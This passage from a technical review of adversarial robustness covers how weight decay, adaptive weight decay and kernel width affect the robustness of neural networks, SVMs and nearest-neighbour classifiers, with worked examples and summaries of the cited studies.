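Unfortunately, the scores shrink too. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, point out that in a ReLU network with l layers and no biases or normalisation layers, multiplying every weight by λ multiplies the scores by λ^l. In the four-layer example, the score and its gradient both fall to 65.6% of their old values, and the boundary does not move.

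As with a linear classifier, any benefit must come through the training loss. In the earlier example with two classes, cutting the correct class's lead from 6 to 3.94 raises the rival's probability from 0.0025 to 0.019, almost eight times as much. This probability equals the size of the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the lead, so correctly classified images regain some influence over the weights. Training can then lower the loss by finding functions that give those images a larger lead for the same weight norm.

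Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, draw on a result suggesting that, with very weak weight decay and long training, the network approaches a solution of a problem much like the SVM's, which minimises the sum of squared weights while keeping every training score yᵢf(xᵢ) at 1 or more. This condition rules out pure rescaling. If S is the sum of squared weights and l is the number of layers, the product of the layer norms is at most (S/l)^(l/2), so every training point lies at least (l/S)^(l/2) from the boundary. Lowering S therefore raises the guaranteed minimum distance, but that distance can be very small, such as 0.0016 for four layers and S = 100.

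Patel and Montúfar study how densely the boundaries between a ReLU network's linear pieces are packed near the data. They prove that small weights limit this density and that the density limits the average input gradient, although the second bound also depends on the Lipschitz constants of the later layers. In a small network trained on 1,000 handwritten digits, density and average gradient both dropped late in training while robustness rose, but this is a correlation over time in one network. In a separate experiment that varied weight decay, stronger decay typically gave a lower density.

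### Evidence from handwritten 8s and 9s

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) tested the effect of weight decay more directly in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* They trained a network with two hidden layers to tell handwritten 8s from 9s and varied the strength of the decay. As it increased, the average input gradient and the error under attack both fell.

They also compared a network with no weight decay to one with a coefficient of 0.01. Each network had 50 units per hidden layer and 5,900 training images, and the attacker could change each of 1,000 test images within an l2 budget. They repeated this on ten random splits of the data. At a budget of 1, they report a p-value below 0.01 for the difference in error. A two-sided binomial test on ten comparisons can give a p-value that low only if the network with weight decay had the lower error all ten times.

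Strengthening regularisation gave the same result in linear SVMs, logistic regression, ridge classifiers and Gaussian-kernel SVMs of fixed width. The strongly and weakly regularised versions had similar ordinary accuracy, so lower accuracy before the attack doesn't by itself explain the gap under attack. Gradient masking is also an unlikely explanation, because the attack followed the gradient of the score itself, which doesn't saturate as cross-entropy does, and ran from two starting points for nonlinear models.

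The falling gradients alone would have been weaker evidence, because rescaling the scores can also shrink gradients. Demontis and colleagues warn against comparing gradient sizes between different kinds of classifier. Their weakly regularised logistic regression had the largest gradients but was not the most vulnerable model.

The pattern also held outside image classification. In Android malware detection with 5,000 binary features, a network trained with a weight decay of 0.005 was harder to fool than one trained without it when the attacker could only add features.

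### How the surrogate's complexity affects transferred attacks

Demontis and colleagues mainly wanted to explain transfer attacks. They call the attacker's substitute model the surrogate. For a small l2 budget ε, the best attack on the surrogate moves the input along the surrogate's loss gradient. The target's loss then rises by approximately

ε × cos θ × ‖∇ℓ‖

where ∇ℓ is the target's own loss gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients. With ε = 1, a target gradient of length 2 and a cosine of 0.3, the loss rises by 0.6, compared with 2 for a white-box attack. Regularising the target can shrink the last factor. The choice of surrogate affects only the cosine.

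Attackers did better with simple surrogates. On the digits, examples built on strongly regularised models transferred better on average than those built on weakly regularised models of the same type. They transferred about as well when the surrogate had only a fifth of the training data. Demontis and colleagues attribute the better transfer to a more stable loss. A complex surrogate's loss changes a lot from one training sample to the next, so an attack on it often stops at a nearby local optimum that other models don't share.

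In a transfer attack used to check for gradient masking, a surrogate as complex as the target may make the target look safer than it is. A more strongly regularised surrogate gives a harder test. This doesn't apply to attacks that corrupt the training data, where the best surrogates generally had about the same level of regularisation as the target.

### Weight decay as an alternative to adversarial training

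Galloway and colleagues went further and argued that weight decay is a sounder defence than adversarial training. They start from a linear classifier, whose score equals ‖w‖ d(x), where d(x) is the signed l2 distance from x to the boundary. Weight decay controls ‖w‖, which sets how sharply the loss differs between points near the boundary and points far from it. Adversarial training with budget ε instead subtracts ε from the distance of every correctly classified point. If ε is larger than most of those distances, nearly all the data falls on the wrong side of the boundary during training, and training can break down, whereas too much weight decay only makes the model underfit.

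Weight decay made the logistic regression that Goodfellow and colleagues had used to tell 3s from 7s more robust to attacks with an l-infinity budget of 0.25. Starting from the difference between the class means, it cut the error under attack from 99% to 59%, while the error on clean images rose from 1.6% to 4%. Adversarial training cut the error under the same attack further, to about 29%, with a similar clean error. But turning about 20 well-chosen pixels white ruined the adversarially trained classifier's accuracy, whereas the classifier with weight decay lost accuracy gradually.

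The linear theory predicts this trade-off. Training against an l-infinity attack acts like an l1 penalty, which concentrates the weights on a few pixels and so helps an attacker who changes only a few. The result is good evidence that adversarial training can leave a model open to other kinds of attack, but it doesn't show that weight decay protects better against the attack the defender has in mind.

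Galloway and colleagues trained a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network had about 185,000 parameters and no normalisation layers. At l-infinity budgets below 16/255, adding weight decay of 0.001 raised the network's accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, usually by 3 to 6 percentage points. The largest gain was 6.8 points, at 5/255. Above 16/255, the network without weight decay did better.

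They also compared their small network with the much larger, adversarially trained one of Mądry and colleagues. The small network was more accurate only at perturbation budgets above 40/255. Its accuracy had already fallen to about 15% at 16/255, so by 40/255 it was not far above the 10% expected from guessing. Its advantage was clearer when 26% of the pixel values were randomly swapped, with 63% accuracy against 32%. Random swapping tests tolerance to noise, though, and is weak evidence of worst-case robustness. The two networks performed nearly equally against a targeted attack that made large changes to a few pixels.

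### The number of input dimensions

Photographs also have more input values than handwritten digits, which makes gradients harder to control. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, prove that before training, in many standard architectures, the l1 norm of the loss gradient (the relevant norm for l-infinity attacks) grows with the square root of the number of input values.

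This is because designers usually set a unit's initial weights to a typical size of 1/√d, where d is the number of inputs, so that its output doesn't grow with d. The l1 norm of the d weights is then about √d. Goodfellow and colleagues had assumed that weights keep their size as d grows, which makes the l1 norm grow in proportion to d. With the correction, quadrupling the number of pixels in the earlier 784-pixel example would reduce the l-infinity distance from 0.128 to 0.064, instead of to 0.032. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, about four times as many as a handwritten digit, so the expected gradient is about twice as large.

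Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that this growth persisted after training, but weakened and eventually disappeared as they increased regularisation. They regularised with either a direct penalty on the input gradient or adversarial training with PGD. The two are closely related when the perturbation size ε is small, because training on an equal mix of clean and perturbed images adds approximately ε/2 times the dual norm of the loss gradient to the loss. Weight decay does not penalise this gradient directly, so their result may not apply to it.

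### A network that weight decay did not protect

In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, on clean CIFAR-10 images with weight decay alone, at several strengths. They attacked it with 20 steps of PGD at an l-infinity budget of 8/255. Weight decay gave no robustness at any strength, a result they describe as expected.

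This appears to contradict the experiment on 8s and 9s. Some of the conflict may come from how the two studies measure success. Demontis and colleagues compared two networks at a moderate perturbation budget, on an easy task with two classes. If weight decay doubled a ResNet18's typical distance to the boundary from 1/255 to 2/255, an attack at 8/255 would still succeed on almost every image, so the improvement wouldn't show. The strength of the attack explains less of the conflict, since the one Demontis and colleagues used could run for up to 1,000 steps and so was not weak.

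The gain that Galloway and colleagues reported is harder to reconcile, because they used the same photographs and also attacked with 20 steps of PGD, at budgets that included 8/255. They differed in using a small, shallow network and training it with label smoothing, which replaces the all-or-nothing training labels with slightly softer ones.

Normalisation may matter most. A standard ResNet18 contains batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's output to a fixed spread across a batch of images. Halving the weights just before such a layer leaves the network's output unchanged, so weight decay there hardly constrains the function the network computes. It mainly affects the effective learning rate, because a gradient step of a given size changes the direction of a short weight vector more than that of a long one. The final layer usually has no normalisation after it, so decay can still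 shrink the class scores. None of these studies varied normalisation on its own, so this remains a hypothesis.

Another experiment by Lunk and colleagues suggests that depth and normalisation are only part of the explanation. They trained networks with a single hidden layer and no normalisation to tell frogs from ships. Adversarial training gave more robustness than ordinary training, with or without weight decay. The decay coefficient was only about 0.0003, so a stronger penalty might have given more robustness.

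Architecture also changes how weight decay affects training. *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?* (Saether, Kolic et al., 2026) measured sharpness, which is how steeply the loss curves as the weights change. In convolutional networks, weight decay damped the oscillations that appear when sharpness reaches the limit of stable training. In fully connected networks, strong enough decay kept sharpness well below that limit. Sharpness concerns changes to the weights, not the input, so these results don't settle how weight decay affects robustness, but they are a reason not to assume that different architectures respond to it in the same way.

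The preference for weight decay over adversarial training has not held up in general. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, weight decay alone gave the ResNet18 no robustness, while adversarial training with a well-chosen decay coefficient gives a large network a robust accuracy of about 45%. Weight decay is more useful as part of adversarial training, where its strength matters a good deal.

### Robust overfitting

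During ordinary training, test accuracy often keeps improving or levels off long after the network fits the training data. In adversarial training, by contrast, robust accuracy on test images typically peaks and then falls while robust accuracy on the training images keeps climbing. Rice, Wong and Kolter named this robust overfitting in 2020. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had earlier noticed that networks' input gradients also differed strikingly between training and test images.

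In *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022) adversarially trained a large WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with different weight decay coefficients. They trained for 200 epochs (passes through the training data) with a perturbation budget of 8/255. With weak decay, robust accuracy on held-out images fell towards the end of training. Strong decay prevented the fall but also stopped the network from fitting the training images, so robust accuracy was lower overall. Even the best fixed coefficient they found, 0.00089, left some overfitting.

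A fixed coefficient has different effects at different stages, because the gradient of the training loss changes in size while the coefficient does not. Adaptive weight decay recalculates the coefficient at every step t:

λₜ = a × ‖gₜ‖ / ‖wₜ‖

Here wₜ is the vector of all the network's weights, gₜ is the gradient of the loss with respect to those weights, and a is a constant that the designer chooses. The update is then

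wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η(gₜ + λ̄ₜwₜ)

where η is the learning rate and λ̄ₜ is a running average, equal to 0.9λₜ + 0.1λ̄ₜ₋₁. The rule keeps the pull of weight decay at about a fixed fraction of the pull of the loss. With a = 0.022, the value used for CIFAR-10, that fraction is 2.2%. If the gradient has length 1 and the weights have length 35, the coefficient is 0.0006. If the weights shrink to length 7 while the gradient stays the same, it rises to 0.003.

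Ghiasi and colleagues compared the best adaptive setting with the best fixed coefficient on six image datasets. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Dataset | Clean, fixed | Clean, adaptive | Robust, fixed | Robust, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.3 | 87.1 | 45.2 | 50.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.2 | 61.4 | 22.5 | 27.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 47.9 | 48.5 | 16.7 | 19.7 |
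| SVHN (house numbers) | 92.0 | 93.0 | 44.2 | 47.1 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 84.0 | 85.4 | 78.7 | 79.2 |
| Flowers | 91.0 | 90.4 | 32.4 | 39.2 |

Robust accuracy rose on all six datasets, and clean accuracy fell only on Flowers. The researchers had already used early stopping, the simplest remedy for robust overfitting, with both methods, keeping the version of each network that did best on held-out images under attack. The gains are therefore in addition to any from early stopping. Because the researchers tested with AutoAttack, gradient masking is a less likely explanation than it would be with PGD alone.

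Part of adaptive decay's advantage over a fixed coefficient depends on how well that coefficient suits the rest of the training setup. When Ghiasi and colleagues switched to ASAM, an optimiser that looks for weights around which the loss stays low, their old fixed coefficient gave 22.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100. Retuning it from 0.0005 to 0.0028 raised this to 26.4%. Adaptive decay reached 29.5% without retuning, close to the 29.8% of the best published method for that architecture without extra data. On CIFAR-10, it beat the next best method in their comparison by only 0.1 points.

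The adaptive method also produced much smaller weights, whose overall norm on CIFAR-10 fell from 35.6 to 7.1. Because WideResNets use batch normalisation, this does not imply that the input gradients shrank by a similar factor. The benefit may come more from better optimisation. On four of the six datasets, the adaptively trained network even reached a lower value of the fixed-decay training objective than the network trained to minimise it.

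## Why kernel width can help or hurt

Increasing weight decay always increases regularisation, but widening a kernel can increase or decrease it. A narrow Gaussian kernel lets the score change steeply over short distances. But it also fits neighbouring points with opposite labels using small coefficients, whereas a wide kernel needs large coefficients that nearly cancel. Which effect matters more depends on how far apart the classes are and whether any training labels are wrong.

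### A bound on the slope

A kernel classifier's score is linear in the feature vector Φ(x), so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how much it can differ between two inputs a distance r apart:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ × ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖ = ‖f‖ √(2 − 2 exp(−γr²))

*Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (2022) derives this inequality and treats the function norm as a kind of Lipschitz constant. To get an ordinary Lipschitz constant, note that 1 − e⁻ᵘ is never more than u. The square root is therefore at most √(2γ) r, and

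L ≤ √(2γ) ‖f‖ = ‖f‖/σ

*Lipschitz bounds for integral kernels* (Reverdi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that √(2γ) is the exact Lipschitz constant of the Gaussian feature map, so no smaller factor works for every function. For any kernel that depends only on the difference between its inputs, the kernel's curvature at r = 0, where the inputs are equal, determines the constant. The Laplacian kernel has a sharp peak at that point, so its constant is infinite.

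A Laplacian classifier trained on finitely many points has a slope of at most Σ|αᵢ|/σ, even though the constant is infinite. But the function norm alone no longer limits the slope, and the guarantee it gives is weaker. For an input whose score is half the function norm, the first inequality rules out a label change within 0.52σ for a Gaussian kernel, while the same argument gives only 0.13σ for a Laplacian kernel.

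Dividing the score by the slope bound gives a guaranteed distance of |f(x)|/(√(2γ)‖f‖). A wider kernel (smaller γ) would increase this distance if ‖f‖ stayed the same. But fitting the same labels with a different width changes ‖f‖, so widening the kernel can increase or reduce the guaranteed distance.

### Three points with alternating labels

Take training points at 0, 1 and 2 with labels +1, −1 and +1, and fit them exactly. Solving Kα = y gives the squared norm

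‖f‖² = 1 + 2/(1 − e^(−γ))²

The score at each training point is +1 or −1, so the guaranteed distance there is one divided by the slope bound.

| γ | Function norm | Slope bound | Guaranteed distance | True distance from point 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14.9 | 6.7 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 7.7 | 0.13 | 0.50 |

The slope bound is U-shaped in γ. At γ = 0.1, the three kernel functions are so wide that they almost coincide, and the fit needs coefficients of about 58, −106 and 58 to produce scores of only ±1. As γ approaches zero, the norm grows like √2/γ and the bound like 2/√γ. At γ = 10, the kernel functions barely overlap, the coefficients are almost exactly +1, −1 and +1, and the norm is close to its minimum of √3. Narrowing the kernel further barely reduces the norm, so the bound grows like √(6γ). The guarantee is strongest at γ ≈ 1, where σ is about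 0.7 times the spacing between the points.

The true distance from point 0 to the boundary starts at 0.29 for an extremely wide kernel and rises steadily towards 0.5 as the kernel narrows. Between γ = 1 and γ = 10, the guarantee falls by more than half even though the boundary moves further from point 0.

As the kernel narrows, the middle point's distance to the boundary falls from 0.71 to 0.5, which is as much as each outer point gains. Still, both the smallest distance and the average over the three points increase. With a Laplacian kernel, the boundary in this example lies at 0.5 for every width, because in one dimension an exact Laplacian fit between two neighbouring training points depends only on their labels.

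The guarantee differs from the truth partly because the bound is loose. At γ = 10, the bound on the slope is 7.7, but the steepest slope anywhere is about 2.8. *Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness* (2020) also reports that the norm-based bound is loose for kernel methods, and gives a significantly tighter estimate based on the largest eigenvalue of a matrix.

Even a perfect estimate of the Lipschitz constant would leave the guaranteed distance well short of the actual distance to the boundary. An isolated Gaussian bump of height 1 has a steepest slope of 0.86√γ, which is 8.6 at γ = 100. The guaranteed distance is then 0.12, although the boundary is still at 0.5. Hein and Andriushchenko's local guarantee doesn't help either, because the steepest part of the bump is only 0.07 from the training point. A very narrow kernel produces the reverse of their ideal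 classifier, because its score falls steeply near the data and is almost flat at the boundary. At x = 0.4 the score is about 0.0000001, which still gives the correct label because the nearest opposing point contributes even less.

Hein and Andriushchenko recommend replacing the function norm with a penalty on the input gradients at the training points. They argue that the norm also penalises higher-order derivatives, which are irrelevant to robustness. On handwritten digits, their penalty gave Gaussian-kernel classifiers a lower test error than the norm penalty, and attacks had to change the images more to succeed. But their attack relied on the gradient at the starting point, so a penalty that flattens the score around the data could also have made the attack less effective.

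### A vanishing gradient and a fixed boundary

Two training points are enough to separate the gradient from the boundary completely. Suppose the score is

f(x) = exp(−γx²) − exp(−γ(x − 1)²)

The boundary is at 0.5 for any kernel width, because the two terms are equal there. At x = 0 the first term peaks and has zero slope, so the whole gradient, of size 2γe^(−γ), comes from the distant second term.

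The size of the gradient is 0.18 at γ = 0.1, peaks at 0.74 at γ = 1, and falls to 0.0009 at γ = 10. Anyone who judged robustness by gradient size would conclude that γ = 1 is the most vulnerable setting and that γ = 10 is about 800 times safer. The first-order estimates of the distance to the boundary are 0.53 at γ = 0.1, 0.86 at γ = 1 and 1,101 at γ = 10. The true distance is 0.5, so only the estimate for the widest kernel (γ = 0.1) is close.

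A tiny gradient does not necessarily stop an attack, because the attacker can use its direction and choose the step size separately. But the gradient can also point the wrong way. An attacker starting from x = −0.1 needs to move right to reach the boundary, but the training point at 0 is also to the right, and moving towards it raises the score. For γ below about 2, the opposing point at 1 has the stronger effect, so following the gradient downhill leads to the boundary. For larger γ, the attack moves left, away from both points, and the score falls towards zero but never becomes negative.

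Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, give the general formula for the γ at which this reversal happens. They also trained two Gaussian-kernel SVMs on a two-feature dataset, one with a wider kernel (γ = 100) and one with a narrower kernel (γ = 10,000). Both classified every test point correctly. From the same two starting points, gradient descent reached the wider-kernel model's boundary, but on the narrower-kernel model it moved away or needed many more steps. The attack tends to get stuck when the gap between opposing support vectors (the training points with non-zero coefficients) is larger than the kernel width. Han and Rubinstein note that the attack makes an input less like its original class without necessarily making it more like another.

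Dividing the scores by a constant fixes gradient masking under the cross-entropy loss, but it can't correct a gradient that points the wrong way. Comparing the logarithms of the two terms can. Their difference, γ(1 − 2x), is linear in x, so following its slope leads to the boundary from any starting point, and a first-order estimate from x = 0 gives exactly 0.5. Narrow kernels have misdirected gradient attacks on real SVMs in the same way.

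### Very wide kernels

As the kernel widens, the exact fit to the three alternating points approaches the parabola 2(x − 1)² − 1. More generally, exact fits in one dimension with an increasingly wide Gaussian kernel approach the polynomial through the training points. *Worst-case optimal approximation with increasingly flat Gaussian kernels* (2019) cites a proof by Robert Schaback that a polynomial limit also exists in higher dimensions, however the points are arranged.

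The reason is visible when the Gaussian kernel is written as a series:

exp(−γ(x − x′)²) = exp(−γx²) exp(−γx′²) Σₖ (2γ)ᵏ(xx′)ᵏ/k!

When γ is small, the higher powers have tiny weights, so using them greatly increases the function norm. A coefficient of 1 on xᵏ adds roughly k!/(2γ)ᵏ to the squared norm. At γ = 0.01, that is 50 for a linear term, 5,000 for a quadratic term and 750,000 for a cubic term. A ridge penalty that barely affects the linear term can therefore remove the cubic term almost entirely.

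The strength of the regularisation thus determines which polynomial a wide kernel's predictions resemble. *Gaussian Process Regression in the Flat Limit* (Barthelmé, Amblard and colleagues, 2022) proves this for Gaussian process regression, whose average prediction is the same as that of kernel ridge regression. As the regularisation weakens, the predictions change from the best-fitting constant to the best-fitting line, then the best-fitting parabola, and so on. With less smooth kernels, such as the Laplacian, the predictions can instead approach splines, which are curves made of pieces joined together. So a very wide kernel with a suitable ridge penalty gives a low-capacity model, but with no penalty it still fits every label, using a polynomial of whatever degree that takes.

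How an SVM behaves as its Gaussian kernel widens depends on how C changes with the width σ. Keerthi and Lin show in *Asymptotic Behaviors of Support Vector Machines with Gaussian Kernel* that widening the kernel at a fixed C eventually gives every input the label of the larger class. If C grows in proportion to σ², the classifier approaches an ordinary linear SVM. When σ is large, the kernel is approximately 1 − r²/(2σ²), and the part that distinguishes the inputs is x·x′/σ². This term shrinks as σ grows, and multiplying C by σ² compensates for that.

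A study that varies the width at a fixed C therefore also varies the effective strength of regularisation. At large widths, the classifier can become constant, so no attack can change its output. If 60% of inputs belong to the larger class, a model that always predicts that class is useless but has a robust accuracy of 60% at any perturbation budget.

### Very narrow kernels

At the other extreme, each training point is similar only to itself. The kernel matrix K approaches the identity matrix, and kernel ridge regression gives αᵢ = yᵢ/(1 + λ). The ridge penalty now only multiplies the score by a constant, so it no longer affects the classifier's decisions.

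The nearest training point then has nearly all the influence on the vote. If γ = 100 and the two nearest training points are 0.3 and 0.4 away, their kernel values are e⁻⁹ and e⁻¹⁶, so the nearer one counts for about 1,100 times as much. The classifier behaves like the one-nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training point. Its boundary runs halfway between neighbouring points with different labels, which is why the limit is 0.5 in both examples.

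SVMs usually also have an offset b, which changes the narrow-kernel limit. Away from the training points, every kernel value is close to zero, so the sign of b determines the label. Keerthi and Lin show that the sign of b then gives the label of the larger class. If C is large enough, each training point of the smaller class has a small region around it with its own label, and the SVM assigns the rest of the space to the larger class. If C is too small, the SVM assigns the whole space to the larger class.

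Their formulas give the size of the islands. With 60 training points in one class, 40 in the other and C above 1.2, the offset is 0.2 and each point of the smaller class has a coefficient of 1.2. An island ends where 1.2 exp(−γr²) falls to 0.2, which is about 1.9σ from its centre. Halving the kernel width therefore halves the distance from those training points to the boundary. New inputs from the smaller class usually land outside the islands, where the SVM misclassifies them even without an attack.

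The same narrow kernel can put the boundary halfway between the classes or wrap it tightly around one of them, depending on whether the model has an offset. Results for narrow kernels in kernel ridge regression don't automatically apply to SVMs.

### One wrong label

A boundary halfway between training points with opposite labels helps robustness only if those labels are correct. Suppose training points lie every 0.1 along a line from 0 to 10, and all should be labelled +1, but the one at 5 is mislabelled −1. A nearest-neighbour rule then misclassifies every input between 4.95 and 5.05.

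If test inputs are spread evenly along the line, this pocket causes an ordinary error of 1%. An attacker who can move each input by up to 0.1 can also push nearby inputs into the pocket, which raises the error to 3%. If the pocket is a ball of radius 0.05 in d dimensions, the inputs within 0.1 of it fill a ball with three times the radius and 3ᵈ times the volume. In ten dimensions that is a factor of 59,049, so a pocket too small to show up in a test of ordinary accuracy can make a large share of inputs vulnerable.

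A wider kernel can remove the pocket by letting the correctly labelled neighbours outvote the mislabelled point. If every training point has a vote of equal size, weighted by the Gaussian kernel, the pocket disappears once σ exceeds about 0.08, slightly less than the spacing between the points. But this works only if the classifier is free to disagree with a training label. A kernel model that interpolates reproduces the wrong label at every width, and some pocket always remains. (Exact fitting also makes regression models more vulnerable when their training data are noisy.)

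More training data can make the nearest-neighbour rule more vulnerable to attack. If a fixed share of labels is wrong, the distance from a typical input to the closest mislabelled point shrinks towards zero as the training set grows. Eventually almost every input has a misclassified region within the attacker's reach, even though most inputs still get the right label when nobody attacks.

### Which voting rules become robust

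More data does help when classes are correctly labelled and have a gap between them. In *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?*, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020) study classifiers that take a weighted vote of the training labels, including nearest-neighbour rules and kernel votes. They assume that points from different classes are always more than 2r apart, which makes perfect robust accuracy possible at a budget of r. They ask which rules approach this accuracy at any slightly smaller budget as the training set grows.

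An older theorem by Charles Stone gives conditions under which such a vote reaches the best possible ordinary accuracy. One condition is that training points far from a typical input lose their influence on the vote there. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri strengthen this condition by requiring distant points to lose their influence everywhere the attacker could move the input, including places where no data occur.

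The nearest-neighbour rule satisfies the stronger condition if the number of neighbours k becomes a vanishing fraction of the training set. Even k = 1 is enough when the classes are separated. A kernel vote satisfies it if the width shrinks to zero and the kernel falls off faster than any power of distance, as the Gaussian and the Laplacian do. An input in the gap between two classes is many kernel widths from every training point, but a kernel with a fast-falling tail still gives the nearer class almost all the weight.

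They show what can go wrong with a different tail, where the kernel levels off at a constant value beyond a certain distance. Suppose 10% of the data sit at −1, labelled −1, and 90% sit at +1, labelled +1. If the width is small, every training point has equal weight at −0.7, so the classifier predicts the majority label, +1. An attacker who can shift inputs by 0.3 can therefore fool the classifier on every input at −1, even though its accuracy on unaltered inputs is perfect.

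Histogram classifiers have a similar weakness. They divide the input space into cells, split any cell that contains many training points, and take a vote within each cell. An empty cell gets a default label. In one of Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's examples, the positive class lies between 0 and 0.25, the negative class lies between 0.5 and 1, and the empty cell between them has the default label −1. Positive inputs above 0.15 are within 0.1 of the region labelled −1. If the classes are equally common, robust accuracy is 80% at a budget of 0.1, however much training data the classifier has.

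Their experiment on two noiseless interlocking crescents agrees with the theory. As the training set grew, robust accuracy at an l-infinity budget of 0.1 approached 100% for the one-nearest-neighbour rule and fell towards 50% for the histogram. They used attacks that find the closest adversarial example exactly, so gradient masking can't explain the difference.

When classes overlap or labels are noisy, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri first apply adversarial pruning, a method from earlier work. It keeps the largest set of training points in which points with opposite labels are more than 2r apart. In the example with one wrong label, it would delete the mislabelled point. They prove that nearest-neighbour rules and kernel votes whose weights fall quickly with distance approach the best possible robust accuracy when trained on the remaining points. On noisy crescents with a budget of 0.09, pruning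 followed by the one-nearest-neighbour rule reached about 80% robust accuracy.

Averaging over more neighbours is another way to deal with noise. In *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021) drop the single budget r and aim for a classifier that is as accurate as possible and assigns inputs outside the data the label of the nearest region. They prove that the nearest-neighbour rule reaches this goal on every distribution only if the number of neighbours, k, grows faster than the logarithm of the number of training points, n. For ordinary accuracy, k can grow arbitrarily slowly, as long as it grows without limit and remains a vanishing fraction of n.

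The logarithm arises because the vote has to be right everywhere at once. Suppose 20% of a million labels are wrong. If we divide the points into groups of five neighbours, the wrong label has a majority in about 5.8% of the groups, which gives about 11,600 potential pockets. With groups of 51, the expected number is about 0.02. The chance of a wrong majority falls exponentially with the group size k, while the number of groups grows with the number of points n, so k has to grow faster than log n.

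For kernel votes, they give a sufficient condition that requires the width to shrink slowly. With a Gaussian kernel, it must shrink more slowly than 1/√(log n), which is 0.27 for a million training points and still 0.19 for a trillion, so the kernel can hardly narrow. They tested a Laplacian kernel and a polynomial kernel, which falls off more slowly, on circles of data with 20% of labels flipped. Both reached good ordinary accuracy. The Laplacian kernel's robust accuracy approached the 80% maximum, but the polynomial kernel's got worse for larger perturbations. Each measurement used only 60 test points, but the attack searched a grid of allowed changes, so it was unlikely to miss one that worked.

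### How much to smooth

These theorems are asymptotic and don't specify how wide the kernel should be for a given amount of data and a given attacker. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, derive the best achievable rates when classes blend into each other with no gap. Their classifier divides the input space into cells and fits a polynomial in each. The bandwidth h, the side length of a cell, plays the same role as a kernel width.

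They first relate the excess error under attack to two quantities. One is the ordinary excess error, which is how far the classifier's error without an attack exceeds the best possible. The other is the probability that an input lies within the attacker's reach of the decision boundary. The excess error under attack is always between half the sum of these quantities and the full sum. A classifier can therefore reduce its error under attack by having less boundary near the data, even if it misclassifies a few more inputs without an attack.

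Let β measure how smoothly the probability of the positive label varies with the input, with larger values meaning smoother. If this smoothness is the same in every direction, the recommended bandwidth is of the order of

h ≈ n^(−1/(2β+d)) or r^(1/(β+1)), whichever is larger

where r is the attacker's l2 budget and d is the number of input dimensions. The n term is the usual compromise between averaging too few points and blurring real detail.

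The r term comes from choosing which details to keep. In a stretch of width h where the more likely label briefly switches, the label probability can move only about hᵝ past one half, so ignoring the switch adds about hᵝ × h, or h^(β+1), to the ordinary error. Following the switch creates two extra boundaries with vulnerable inputs on either side, which adds about r to the adversarial error. Ignoring the switch therefore adds less error whenever h is below r^(1/(β+1)).

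With β = 1, d = 1 and 1,000 training points, the n term is 0.1. An attack budget of 0.04 raises the recommended bandwidth to 0.2. In regression under attack, the corresponding term is r, so the bandwidth would stay at 0.1. Classification needs more smoothing because a small change in the score can flip a label. These formulas omit constant factors, so they show how the bandwidth should scale but not which σ to use for a particular dataset.

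The extra smoothing can reduce ordinary accuracy. In one case that Zhang and colleagues work out, with r = n^(−1/2), the best excess error under attack shrinks like n^(−3/8). If the classifier must also achieve the best rate for ordinary error, its excess error under attack shrinks no faster than n^(−1/3). Ignoring constants, that makes it about 1.8 times as large for a million training points.

This advice to smooth more is compatible with the success of very narrow kernels on separated classes. When the gap between the classes contains no data, and so no wrong labels, a narrow kernel acts like a nearest-neighbour classifier and puts a single boundary in the middle. Where the classes overlap, it fits chance variations in the labels and creates extra boundaries around them that an attacker can use.

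Designers rarely know β or the amount of label noise, so Zhang and colleagues choose the bandwidth by measuring error under attack on held-out data. They prove that this method achieves the best rate in most of the cases they consider. In a simulation with 400 training points, the method's advantage over choosing the bandwidth by ordinary accuracy grew with the attacker's budget, while ordinary error rose only modestly. However, with a Gaussian kernel and a gradient attack, the method could favour a narrow kernel merely because the gradients vanish.

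## Narrow Gaussian kernels in support vector machines

Han and Rubinstein found, using handwritten digits, that a narrow Gaussian kernel can make a standard gradient attack on an SVM fail almost every time without reducing accuracy on unaltered images. They then removed much of this apparent protection by changing what the attack minimised. Their experiments followed claims that classifiers built from Gaussian functions resist adversarial examples.

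### Radial-basis networks

A radial basis function (RBF) depends only on the distance between an input and a fixed centre, as the Gaussian kernel does. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a shallow RBF network in which the probability of a class is

p(y = 1 | x) = exp((x − μ)ᵀβ(x − μ))

Here μ is the centre, and the matrix β makes the exponent negative everywhere except at μ. The probability therefore falls towards zero in every direction from μ, whereas a linear model becomes more confident the further an input is from the decision boundary.

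They attacked the network on handwritten digits with the one-step fast gradient sign method, at an l-infinity budget of 0.25.

| Model | Error under attack | Average confidence in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| RBF network | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Linear softmax classifier | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | 89.4% | 97.6% |

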